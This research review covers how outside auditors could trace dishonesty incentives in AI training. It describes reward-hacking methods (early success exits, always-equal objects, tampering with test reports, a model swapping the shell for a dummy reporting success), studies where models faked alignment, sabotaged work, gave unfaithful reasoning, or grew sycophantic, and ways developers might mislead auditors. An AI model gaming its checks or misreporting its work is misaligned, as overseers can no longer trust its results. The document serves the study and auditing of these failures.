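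Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. For example, a program can exit with a success code before the tests have run, return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, or tamper with the file that controls how the tests report their results. Submitting such a program as a solution misleads whoever relies on it. A checker that accepts it creates an incentive for dishonesty, because the model earns nothing for admitting that it couldn't solve the task.

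MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about such hacks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks worked. The model learned to hack, and in tests unrelated to the training tasks it also began to pretend to share its developer's aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage work. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behaviour. Training on the documents alone had no such effect.

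Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The last, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the model from associating the hacks with being bad.

The environments were real, but the researchers gave the model its knowledge of the hacks, so the experiment doesn't show that any released Claude model developed this way. Outsiders can't rerun it because Anthropic keeps the weights and training software private, so two groups have tried to reproduce the result with open models.

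One group used OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). They chose OLMo because its intermediate checkpoints let them insert about 70,000 invented documents before any post-training. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack in most runs. With the documents alone, only the two OLMo models learned to hack.

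The wider misalignment varied widely between tests. The two OLMo 7B runs with documents had average misalignment scores of 12.8 and 10.0 percent, and the two 32B runs 6.3 and 5.7 percent. Most of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The first 7B run failed that test 65 percent of the time, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 and 5.5 percent of the questions in two other tests. A 7B model trained in the same way with the hacks disabled also became more misaligned, so the hacking may not explain all of the 7B result. Also unlike in Anthropic's findings, the documents alone raised the 32B model's misalignment score before any reinforcement learning.

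The same group found unfaithful explanations in some runs, where OLMo reasoned through the programming problem as if it meant to solve it, then submitted a hack. This happened more often when the researchers penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, but they compared only a few runs and do not claim that the penalty was the cause. Another researcher deleted the reasoning from one of the published checkpoints and found that it still hacked in 20 of 20 attempts, so the hack did not depend on the written reasoning. Ai2 dropped this penalty from OLMo 3's own reinforcement learning. If the penalty does cause unfaithful explanations, an audit of Ai2's recipe would miss a problem that could affect developers who kept the penalty.

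The second group trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a wider range of coding environments and told them nothing about the hacks. Both learned to hack, and they also hacked more often in unfamiliar coding environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once replaced the command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. But learning to hack barely changed either model's scores on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, which stayed near zero. Both models can become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code. The researchers think their reinforcement learning may have been too weak or too narrowly focused on software to have this effect. OpenAI also reported finding no misaligned behaviour when it ran some of the same tests on one of its own models, although that model rarely hacked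 successfully during training.

Learning to exploit a faulty checker thus carries over well between quite different models. The further step from hacking to general misalignment does not carry over well, and it is unclear whether the models, the documents or the environments explain the difference. These replications test whether a frontier developer's findings transfer to open models, but they also give a reason for caution about transfer from open models to frontier ones, because a mechanism that looks strong in one pipeline can be weak or absent in a similar one.

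The teacher mechanism behind OLMo 3's sycophancy has passed some tests of this kind. Blank and colleagues showed that it appears in both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have different base models, and that other contrastive objectives raise sycophancy about as much as DPO does. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one base model or loss function. But Ai2 designed both recipes, and the Tülu experiment reused the same two Qwen teachers.

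### When the same reward changes models in opposite directions

Research on mathematical training suggests that even the direction of a change can be hard to predict. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and replaced the normal checker with progressively worse ones. The first rewarded the answer that the untrained model had given most often in 64 attempts. The second rewarded any answer in a box, right or wrong. The third rewarded only answers that matched a label known to be wrong, and the fourth gave rewards at random half of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and improved with all four checkers.

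| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly did not change or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, even Qwen's gain from the flawed rewards shrank to between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

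The difference seems to come partly from habits the models had before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code, and 60.9 percent of those answers were correct, a much higher share than among its other answers. Training with the flawed rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90 percent or more. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B wrote code in 98 percent of its answers but got only 21 percent of those right, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Rewarding boxed answers or wrong answers made this model worse. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the same two rewards improved its score by 8.9 and 5.5 points. Whether a reward helped or harmed a model depended on which habit it strengthened and how well that habit worked in that model.

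It is harder to explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit at all, since they favour no answer over another on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Tokens that the model already favours can therefore gain more probability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too small to act as a useful signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that a more accurate model benefits because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

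Memorisation is a third possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500 and attributed it to test questions in Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60 percent of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8 percent. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

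Newer results also complicate the idea that random rewards work on Qwen but not on OLMo. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised. Early in pretraining, the model barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later, rewarding correct answers worked, but random rewards had little effect. Once mid-training began, some runs with random rewards improved a great deal.

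In their most careful comparison, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later one 13.7. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. Most of that 4.5 came from a single run that rose from 13.5 to 80 percent; the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards can therefore help OLMo, though unreliably, and the effect depends on the starting checkpoint as well as the model family.

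None of these experiments measured honesty, but they show a limit on what an auditor can infer from a reward alone. A random reward contains no dishonesty incentive by the definition used here, because misleading and honest answers have the same expected reward. Training on it could still strengthen a misleading habit the model already had. An auditor therefore has to examine the starting model as well as the grader to predict the direction of a change.

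Findings of no effect have a similar weakness. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn to use it, and that Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking in a setting where Qwen models of similar size did not. A more capable model may exploit a faulty checker even if OLMo 3 7B doesn't.

### Model size and missing ingredients

There is some evidence that DPO increases sycophantic agreement by a similar amount in two small models. Training on OLMo 3's own preference data raised OLMo 3's rate by 19.1 percentage points and Tülu 3's by 17.2. With different prompts but the same two Qwen teachers, the increases differed more, at 25.6 and 15.6 points. All of these students have seven or eight billion parameters, so an auditor can't extrapolate from the results to a much larger model. Repeating the experiment on OLMo 3 32B would be a sensible next step.

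The gap between fully open models and frontier models is hard to express as one number. Shao and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, the fully open OLMo 2 7B solved 9.0 percent of MATH-500 and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.6 percent, but neither was a frontier model. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct has since scored 93.4 on MATH, so no model can lead it by more than 6.6 points there. MATH is now too easy to measure the remaining gap, which is more likely to show in long tasks that involve tools and repeated decisions.

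Ai2 took OLMo 3's examples of tool use from proprietary OpenAI models and many of its reasoning traces from open-weight models. This choice of teachers suggests that the best fully open models trail both groups but are closer to the open-weight one. Researchers can already run reinforcement learning on open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, and those experiments are closer to the frontier than experiments on OLMo. But they start from a finished model whose earlier training is private. K2 Horizon may narrow the gap in scale, although parameter count is only a loose guide to ability.

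Some of what shapes frontier models is missing from the open recipes or present only on a small scale. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning consists mostly of questions that the model answers in a single response, whereas frontier developers also train models to work through long tasks with tools. Models can mislead in other ways on such tasks, for example by reporting that a job is finished when it isn't. When the Ai2 recipes used a judge to compare pairs of responses, the judge was a language model for most pairs, while OpenAI could collect votes from users through a service with 500 million weekly users. Developers also train models to have a particular character. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates that focused on personality and helpfulness.

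Any of these could make a frontier model more or less misleading than OLMo, and an audit of OLMo doesn't test them. The GPT-4o case suggests that user votes deserve particular attention.

Huang and Cai found that even models trained from the same base yield on different questions, so OLMo 3's weak spots are unlikely to be a good guide to Claude's.

### Carrying over the audit method

Behavioural tests are the easiest part of an audit to reuse, because they need only a model's answers. Huang and Cai mention a companion study that applied their kind of test to eleven closed frontier models. But tests still need some adjustment for a new model. The group that repeated Anthropic's experiment on OLMo found that the original graders sometimes marked gibberish, confusion or a misread question as misalignment. Those graders had worked well on Claude, which makes fewer such mistakes. The group replaced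 them with one stricter grader and got different rates for the same model. A test designed on OLMo could miss misalignment in a frontier model, for example if its questions are so easy that the model never gives in.

Retraining should carry over in principle, since changing one component and measuring the result works the same way at any model size. The design of the comparison matters, however. For GPT-4o, OpenAI tested its changes separately before combining them, and each of the two new signals in the example above would pass such a test. If an auditor instead starts with the complete recipe and removes one signal at a time, the honest answer regains its lead in both cases, which identifies both signals as necessary causes. With ten changes, this takes ten retrained models, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. This method still works only if someone measures sycophancy,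 which OpenAI's release tests did not do at the time.

There is less reason to expect tools that search the training data or read activations to work on frontier models. Filtering data by attribution failed to reduce sycophancy even in OLMo 3, and how well activation tools worked depended on how researchers had planted the flaw.

### The argument for transfer and its weak points

The case for expecting OLMo's teacher effect at the frontier rests on four premises, and they are not equally well supported.

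Applying the findings to frontier models assumes that frontier developers use similar training signals. Delta learning needs only a contrast between two models, as Ai2's experiment on the 7B Think model showed. A company with the strongest model has no stronger teacher to supply the preferred answers, but it could pair its current model with an older or smaller one. Whether any frontier developer does this is not public. If one does, it should expect the problem.

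The next premise is that the training signal, rather than some peculiarity of OLMo, causes the effect. The experiment with swapped labels shows that the signal matters, and the Tülu result makes a peculiarity of OLMo's base model unlikely. However, neither result rules out the possibility that small models generalise from ordinary prompts to users' objections in a way that larger models don't.

The argument also depends on larger models responding to the signal in the same way, which is its weakest point. A more capable student might separate the good writing in the preferred answers from whatever makes a small student give in. The experiments with random rewards show that two checkpoints of one model can respond very differently to identical data. In reply, Blank and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more sycophancy in larger models, and they saw the same tendency among many of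 their teachers. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a model from sycophancy. But those models also differed in training, so the comparison doesn't show how a large model would respond to OLMo 3's pairs.

Finally, the finding carries over only if nothing later in the pipeline undoes the effect. In OLMo 3, reinforcement learning after DPO left the rate of sycophancy almost unchanged, but that stage was not designed to reduce it. Anthropic's success with more varied safety training suggests that other training can counteract a bad incentive. Frontier developers also have reason to look for sycophancy now. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for it and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Tests can miss the relevant form of sycophancy, as the published benchmarks did in Goodfire's study of OLMo 3's data, but a developer that tests how its model responds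 to bare objections to correct answers would probably notice a large rise.

Together, the premises justify looking for this incentive in a private pipeline, but not estimating how often a finished frontier model gives in to its users.

### A prediction that a developer could check

A developer could test the weakest premise without showing its data to anyone. It would first measure how often each of its teacher models gives up a correct answer after an objection that offers no evidence and names no alternative. If many models wrote the preference pairs, the developer can use the weighted average from Blank and colleagues:

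$$\bar g_C = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, g_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of chosen answers that model $i$ wrote, $g_i$ is its rate of giving in, and $\bar g_R$ is the corresponding average for the rejected answers. The prediction is that, among students trained from the same checkpoint on the same prompts, those with a higher $\ln(\bar g_C / \bar g_R)$ will give in more often.

Suppose one model wrote 60 percent of the chosen answers and gives in 20 percent of the time, and another wrote the other 40 percent and gives in 5 percent of the time. Then $\bar g_C$ is 14 percent. If the teachers that wrote the rejected answers average 4 percent, the log-ratio is about 1.25. If the developer replaces those teachers with others that average 12 percent, the log-ratio falls to about 0.15, and the student trained on the new pairs should be less sycophantic.

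In the OLMo experiments, the teachers' size predicted the outcome about as well as their sycophancy did. Only a pair of teachers in which the smaller model is clearly more sycophantic can separate the two explanations, so the developer should include at least one such pair and train students with the labels in both directions.

Each comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds, and the developer should write down the predicted order before starting. The developer should also report results separately for objections that name a wrong answer, because Tülu 3's rate fell on those and rose on the others. If large students show no difference beyond the variation between seeds, even with teachers as far apart as Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the effect probably depends on model size or on something specific to Ai2's recipes.

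## What access an audit of a private pipeline needs

A company could learn whether its model shares OLMo 3's problem by retraining it with different teachers, but outsiders would have to trust the company's report of the result. To reach the conclusion themselves, they would need the company to show them some materials and run some experiments for them. How much access they need depends on the claim they want to support.

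Researchers usually sort access by how far it reaches into the model. With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. An audit of training needs some access from each category, but often much less than full access.

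### The access each task requires

| Task | Minimum access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the final model | Many queries to the version that users get, with the same system prompt and settings | Whether the model misleads in the tested situations, and how often | Whether there is anything to explain |
| Compare stages | Queries to the checkpoints before and after each stage | The stage at which the rate changed | Where in the pipeline to look |
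| Read training data | SFT answers and preference pairs with their labels, and a record of who or what wrote each answer | Whether the data openly teaches the behaviour, and which teachers supplied it | What the labels favoured |
| Query the graders | Scores for the auditor's own answers from each reward model, judge and checker, and the rule that combines them | Whether the reward favours a misleading answer over an honest one | Whether reinforcement learning contains a dishonesty incentive |
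| Attribute behaviour to examples | A score for every training example, and retraining runs without the top-ranked examples and without a random set | That a group of examples caused part of the behaviour | Which examples to remove |
| Retrain with a change | Repeated runs of one stage from its real starting checkpoint, with and without the change, and queries to the resulting models | How much the changed component contributed | Whether the component caused anything |

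Comparing training stages requires little disclosure because the auditor sees only the models' answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists intermediate checkpoints under black-box access. A developer that already lets outsiders query a model before release could also let them query the SFT and DPO checkpoints, without showing any data or weights.

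Reading the training data requires far more disclosure and may reveal less. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3's preference pairs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a later search of the same data, using a language-model judge and several refined probes, found hardly any sign of sycophancy. Removing 30,000 pairs selected by a probe reduced sycophantic behaviour only slightly.

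An auditor of a private pipeline should ask early for a record of which model wrote each answer, before asking to read any answers, because that record can matter more than the text. Tülu 3's preference data is public, but it doesn't include which model produced each response, so Blank and colleagues could not work out the average sycophancy of the recipe's teachers.

Source code is enough to audit a program that checks answers, but to audit a reward model, the auditor needs to be able to score their own answers with it. The auditor also needs the rule that combines the scores, since GPT-4o's April 2025 update showed that signals that look harmless separately can do damage together. DPO has no separate grader, so the auditor relies on the score $s(y)$, which requires the probability of a supplied text under the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. An interface that returns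 probabilities only for text the model has just written is not enough to compute this score.

None of the six tasks requires the auditor to hold a copy of the weights. Attribution uses activations or gradients, but the company can compute those on its own servers and return a ranking. Access to a model's internals can still help an auditor detect lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They trained small networks to distinguish lies from honest replies, and varied the number of training transcripts and the number of layers whose activations the networks received. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no activations. They reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000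 transcripts and that layer. Further layers added almost nothing.

Those networks had learned from models instructed to deceive. On kinds of lie missing from their training, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one new setting, where a model changes its answer under pressure, more access made detection worse. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to weights or training data, so their results help an auditor decide how to look for lies but give little guidance on finding what caused them.

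### Repeating the teacher-swap test inside a company

Suppose a company built half of its preference pairs from a large and a small model of its own, and its chatbot often gives up correct answers when users object. To repeat the OLMo experiment, the auditor would make these requests:

1. Queries to the checkpoints before and after preference tuning. The auditor runs bare objections, objections that name a wrong answer, and neutral remarks, all on questions that both checkpoints answer correctly.
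2. One row of information for each preference pair, giving the part of the dataset it belongs to, a code for the model that wrote each answer, and whether a judge or a fixed rule set the label. The row contains none of the pair's text.
3. Queries to each teacher model, so that the auditor can measure how often it gives in and compute the log-ratio for each part of the dataset.
4. A retraining run on each part of the dataset alone, with the same number of pairs.
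5. For the part that raises the rate most, one run with the chosen and rejected labels swapped and another in which two different teachers answer the same prompts.
6. Repeats of every run with new random seeds, including runs of the unchanged recipe.
7. The settings and logs of every run, to confirm that only the named component changed.

Swapping the labels is the cheapest of these experiments, because nobody has to generate new answers. The number of repeats depends on how large an effect the auditor wants to detect. Suppose runs of an identical recipe vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and staff train three models for each condition. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then

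$$3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points.}$$

With three runs on each side of a comparison, the difference has to exceed about 6.8 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Swapping the labels on OLMo 3's Qwen pairs made a difference of more than 34 points, so three runs each would easily have been enough to detect it. The six-point gap between the two students with OLMo 2 teachers would have needed more runs.

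If a company refuses to give an outsider access to its training system, its staff could do the retraining themselves and return only behavioural scores, with the auditor fixing the conditions, seeds and scoring rules before they begin. Apollo Research's *we need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes something similar for checkpoints and training data. For checkpoints, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the responses. For training data, the evaluator sends grading prompts and receives only the scores.

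A single average per model would hide too much, because the OLMo results varied widely between objections and some students often gave unreadable replies. The auditor also needs the rate for each objection, the share of readable replies and the accuracy of the first answers.

If the staff are honest and careful, this arrangement supports the same causal conclusion as a test that the auditor runs. But it gives the auditor little protection against mistakes or cheating, because staff could use the wrong checkpoint or train the students on the test questions. The auditor can prevent the second problem by withholding the questions until training has finished. Better still, the company can let the auditor query the finished students, so that the auditor no longer has to trust the staff's scoring. The company would give up almost no secrecy, because the students' answers to the test questions reveal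 very little about the recipe.

The auditor could also add a few thousand pairs to each condition's data to teach a harmless habit, such as recommending Italian food in one condition and French food in another. If the student from the first condition recommends French dishes, someone has mixed up the datasets. A dishonest company could add those pairs to any data it liked, so this check is better at detecting mistakes than fraud.

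### Where the access proposals differ

An audit of training needs more than black-box access, because queries to a finished model cannot show which signal produced its behaviour. Casper and colleagues (2024) call black-box access insufficient, which is compatible with the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) that it is the necessary minimum. Cen and Alur value it because it yields evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs more.

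The need for white-box access is less clear. Casper and colleagues illustrate its value with sycophancy towards a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from a model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model very likely isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. That reasoning doesn't help with the objections in the OLMo tests, because a model has to represent an objection to reply to it, whether or not it gives in. The cause of OLMo 3's behaviour was in the training data, which Casper and colleagues class as outside-the-box access. That category is very broad, however, and a developer could satisfy a vague demand for it with a short summary document.

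Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, propose giving researchers the minimum access their work requires, through an interface the developer controls. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early proposal for such structured access, includes letting outsiders study how a model's behaviour changed during training. Granting only the minimum access suits an audit with a definite question, such as the teacher-swap test, but it suits an open search less well, because nobody can specify the minimum needed to find a problem that nobody has thought of.

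In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) organise access by how confident the auditor needs to be. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies and give cost estimates that they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access that bears on training | Cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several checkpoints, token scores, written statements about training | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
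| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, parts of the training data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years | The training data, full access to all models, logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

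At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. AAL-2 should catch negligence and selective reporting of test results, but it assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 should reveal most concealment, and AAL-4 aims to detect deliberate deception even by a well-resourced company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

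An audit of dishonesty incentives doesn't match any one of these levels. Comparing checkpoints is possible at AAL-1, and a list of teachers could come with the data samples at AAL-2. The complete preference dataset would seem to require AAL-3, but the auditor needs it for only one training stage, which is much less than full access to the company. Brundage and colleagues don't list retraining with a changed component as a method at any level. An auditor could therefore reach AAL-2 and still be unable to show what caused a behaviour.

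Charnock and colleagues have a different aim, to find out whether a model can help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. They define three tiers of access. For training data, the lowest tier covers excluded sources and included topics, the middle adds the proportion of hazardous material, and the highest adds details of how the developer selected and generated data, along with controlled searches of the datasets. These tiers suit an audit concerned with what a model has read. Auditors checking for dishonesty also need to know which of two answers the training favoured, and the lists of access and information don't include reward models or preference labels.

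Apollo Research's proposal comes closest to what an audit of a private pipeline requires. Outsiders would examine a frontier model's post-training by testing checkpoints, inspecting data and reviewing decisions. The data would include SFT datasets, the tasks and reward models used in reinforcement learning, and the answers the model gave during that training. For the review of decisions, the developer would record what it noticed during a run and how it responded, for example by adding data or going back to an earlier checkpoint. Only such a record would capture decisions like those in OLMo 3, where "vibe tests" that appear in no dataset influenced the choice between candidate models.

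The proposal is mainly about scheming, meaning a model that pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer, but much of it would also work for ordinary dishonesty. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. For a pilot, the proposal suggests choosing two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave differently, and sharing only the data used between them. In OLMo 3, those would be the SFT and DPO checkpoints, and the data would be about 260,000 preference pairs. From talking to developers' staff, the author has the impression that they believe nearly all current failures have local causes, such as bad SFT data or a broken reward model, and he worries that they have an incentive to think so. OLMo 3's sycophancy doesn't fit that belief so far, because nobody has found a local cause.

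### Objections to deep access

Companies most often object that deep access would expose trade secrets. Apollo Research separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk from those that fit in a sentence. Preference data is mostly valuable in bulk, so the company can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. The name of the model that wrote the chosen answers fits in a sentence, and an auditor who has learned it can't forget it. But the teacher-swap test doesn't need names. If the company labels its teachers A to F, the auditor can still measure how often each one gives in and count its answers.

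Some secrets would remain, such as how the company combines its reward signals. Non-disclosure agreements can cover these, but Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

Weight security is a serious concern because a thief could run a stolen model without any of its safeguards. The company can keep the weights on its servers while the auditor works through an interface or at the company's offices. Casper and colleagues also describe having auditors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Even through an interface, token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and some combinations of weights and activations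 might let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues call the design of a flexible and secure interface an open research problem. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) focuses on these risks and how to mitigate them for closed models. Comparing stages and retraining largely avoid the problem, since the auditor needs only written answers.

Restricting the auditor to answers makes personal data harder to protect when training signals come directly from users. An auditor who suspects a problem with a reward based on thumbs-up ratings may want to read the conversations that received them, but privacy law restricts access to some datasets. The company could remove names and private details, though heavy redaction might also remove the evidence. If the reward mostly favours flattery when users are upset, a privacy team would be most likely to withhold the conversations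 that show this. The auditor can instead write invented conversations for the reward model to score, and have staff retrain the model without that reward. Both tests show the reward's effect, though the auditor may never learn which users' ratings led to it.

Retraining a frontier model is expensive and ties up processors the company wants for other work. But an audit repeats only one stage of post-training and can use part of the data. In OLMo 3, 50,000 delta-learning pairs were enough to more than double the SFT checkpoint's rate. Nine runs of that size would use 450,000 pairs, about 1.7 times the official preference dataset. A shorter run may miss an effect that appears only in a longer one, so the auditor should treat a negative result with caution. Apollo Research adds that assessments of training need not delay a release, because they can run alongside the training or examine an older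 model whose secrets have lost value.

A developer may also disclose selectively, by leaving out a problematic dataset or giving the auditor a model that differs from the public version. Queries alone may not reveal this. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers some queries with the model's response to a different input, using 1,500 small classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. An auditor that saw only the classifier's prediction did no better than chance at spotting the false responses, however many queries it made. Access to the raw score and the internal layers raised detection from 0.50 to roughly 0.7 on average.

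Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards against selective disclosure, including random samples of the logs, comparisons of private with public documents, and protection and rewards for whistleblowers. They also want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as a financial auditor would, if a company refuses access without a good reason. This matters for an audit of training because the refusal may be the only visible sign of a problem.

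The last objection is that auditors may soften their findings if the developer pays them or can end their access. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Independent payment doesn't solve the problem of access, since even an unpaid academic may still want to study the developer's next model. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) therefore recommends an access programme run by an independent intermediary, and GovAI's proposal mentions a neutral third party that could decide what uses of a model to permit. Outsiders also face legal threats. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, lists claims for breach of copyright, contract or terms of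 service, and notes that some commenters asked for legal protection for research into AI risks. An intermediary with power over access would help most, because the developer could no longer punish an unwelcome finding by closing an account.

### Checking that the disclosed data is the data used

If the company shows the auditor 260,000 preference pairs, the auditor needs to know whether the company trained the model on them and whether it has changed them since.

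A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor detect later changes to the dataset. Before training, the company runs the dataset through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and gives the fingerprint to the auditor. Changing even one word produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct another dataset that matches. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, provided the company adds random characters before hashing so that outsiders can't test guesses.

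The company can also arrange the fingerprints in a tree, so that the auditor can check single pairs without seeing the rest. It hashes every pair, then hashes the results two at a time, and continues until one fingerprint remains. To prove that a pair belongs to the dataset, it shows the pair and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree, which for 260,000 pairs means 18 fingerprints. The auditor chooses pairs at random. If the company has since replaced a share $f$ of them, a sample of $k$ pairs includes at least one replacement with a probability of about

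$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

For $f$ = 1 percent and $k$ = 300, this is about 95 percent.

A commitment can't show that the company trained on the committed data, because the company could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. An auditor can partly check this by repeating the training stage with the disclosed data. If the company's model gives in to users 30 percent of the time and three retrained copies do so 12 percent of the time, something is missing from the disclosure. A match is weaker evidence, because many datasets might produce the same rate. With DPO, the auditor can also check whether the company's model separates the chosen from the rejected answers better on the disclosed pairs than on similar new ones. This check averages over thousands of pairs, so it should be more reliable than the attempts to detect single texts in OLMo 2's training data, but it can't reveal pairs that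 the company left out.

A proof of training is meant to show that the data produced the weights. In one possible design, the company saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and commits to each checkpoint and to the order of the training examples. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, has the company rerun them under supervision, and compares each result with the next saved checkpoint. If the run has 100 intervals and the company used hidden data in 5 of them, rerunning 20 would catch at least one of the five about 68 percent of the time and take a fifth of the original computation. Different hardware can produce slightly different weights from the same steps, so the auditor has to allow some margin, and a small manipulation might fit inside it. The auditor must also confirm that the last checkpoint is the model that users receive, in case the company trained it further.

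Tracking how much computing power a company uses can help reveal undisclosed training, but it works best for large runs. Suppose preference tuning takes 0.1 percent of the computing used to build a model, and the records are accurate to within 1 percent. An auditor could not detect a hidden round of preference tuning from those records, because it would be smaller than their margin of error.

Hashing is routine, so a developer could give an auditor a fingerprint of its preference data today. But Brundage and colleagues place proof of training at AAL-3, which they consider at least very difficult currently, and formally verified tools for tamper-evident records at AAL-4, which they consider infeasible. They give 2027 as the date for both levels, on the condition that large investments begin soon.

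Tools that let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets are also immature. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, which runs tests inside a protected area of a processor, but only on small models outside production. Charnock and colleagues think these protected areas, and proofs that reveal nothing except that a computation was correct, probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. For the next few audits, supervised retraining from a committed dataset is probably the most practical check, though the auditor still has to rely on the company for the starting checkpoint.

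## What access outside auditors have now

By early December 2026, outside auditors could see much more than in 2025, when most of them only queried a model shortly before its release. Anthropic has since given one outside team office space and access to internal systems, and OpenAI has agreed to show another team selected checkpoints, training data and the rewards from reinforcement learning. However, the two companies' published terms for outside evaluators did not include retraining, the one experiment that can prove what caused a behaviour.

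### Testing before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the access the company gave outside testers. They received early checkpoints, which are versions of a model from before its release. Some could also read the model's reasoning or use versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI doesn't mention providing copies from before and after each post-training stage. Outside testers checked GPT-5 for deception, among other subjects, but they didn't investigate what taught it to deceive.

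Testers signed contracts that required OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. The contracts treated even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say on which parts of testers' reports went into system cards. Evaluators could publish without approval only if they ran their tests independently on the released model.

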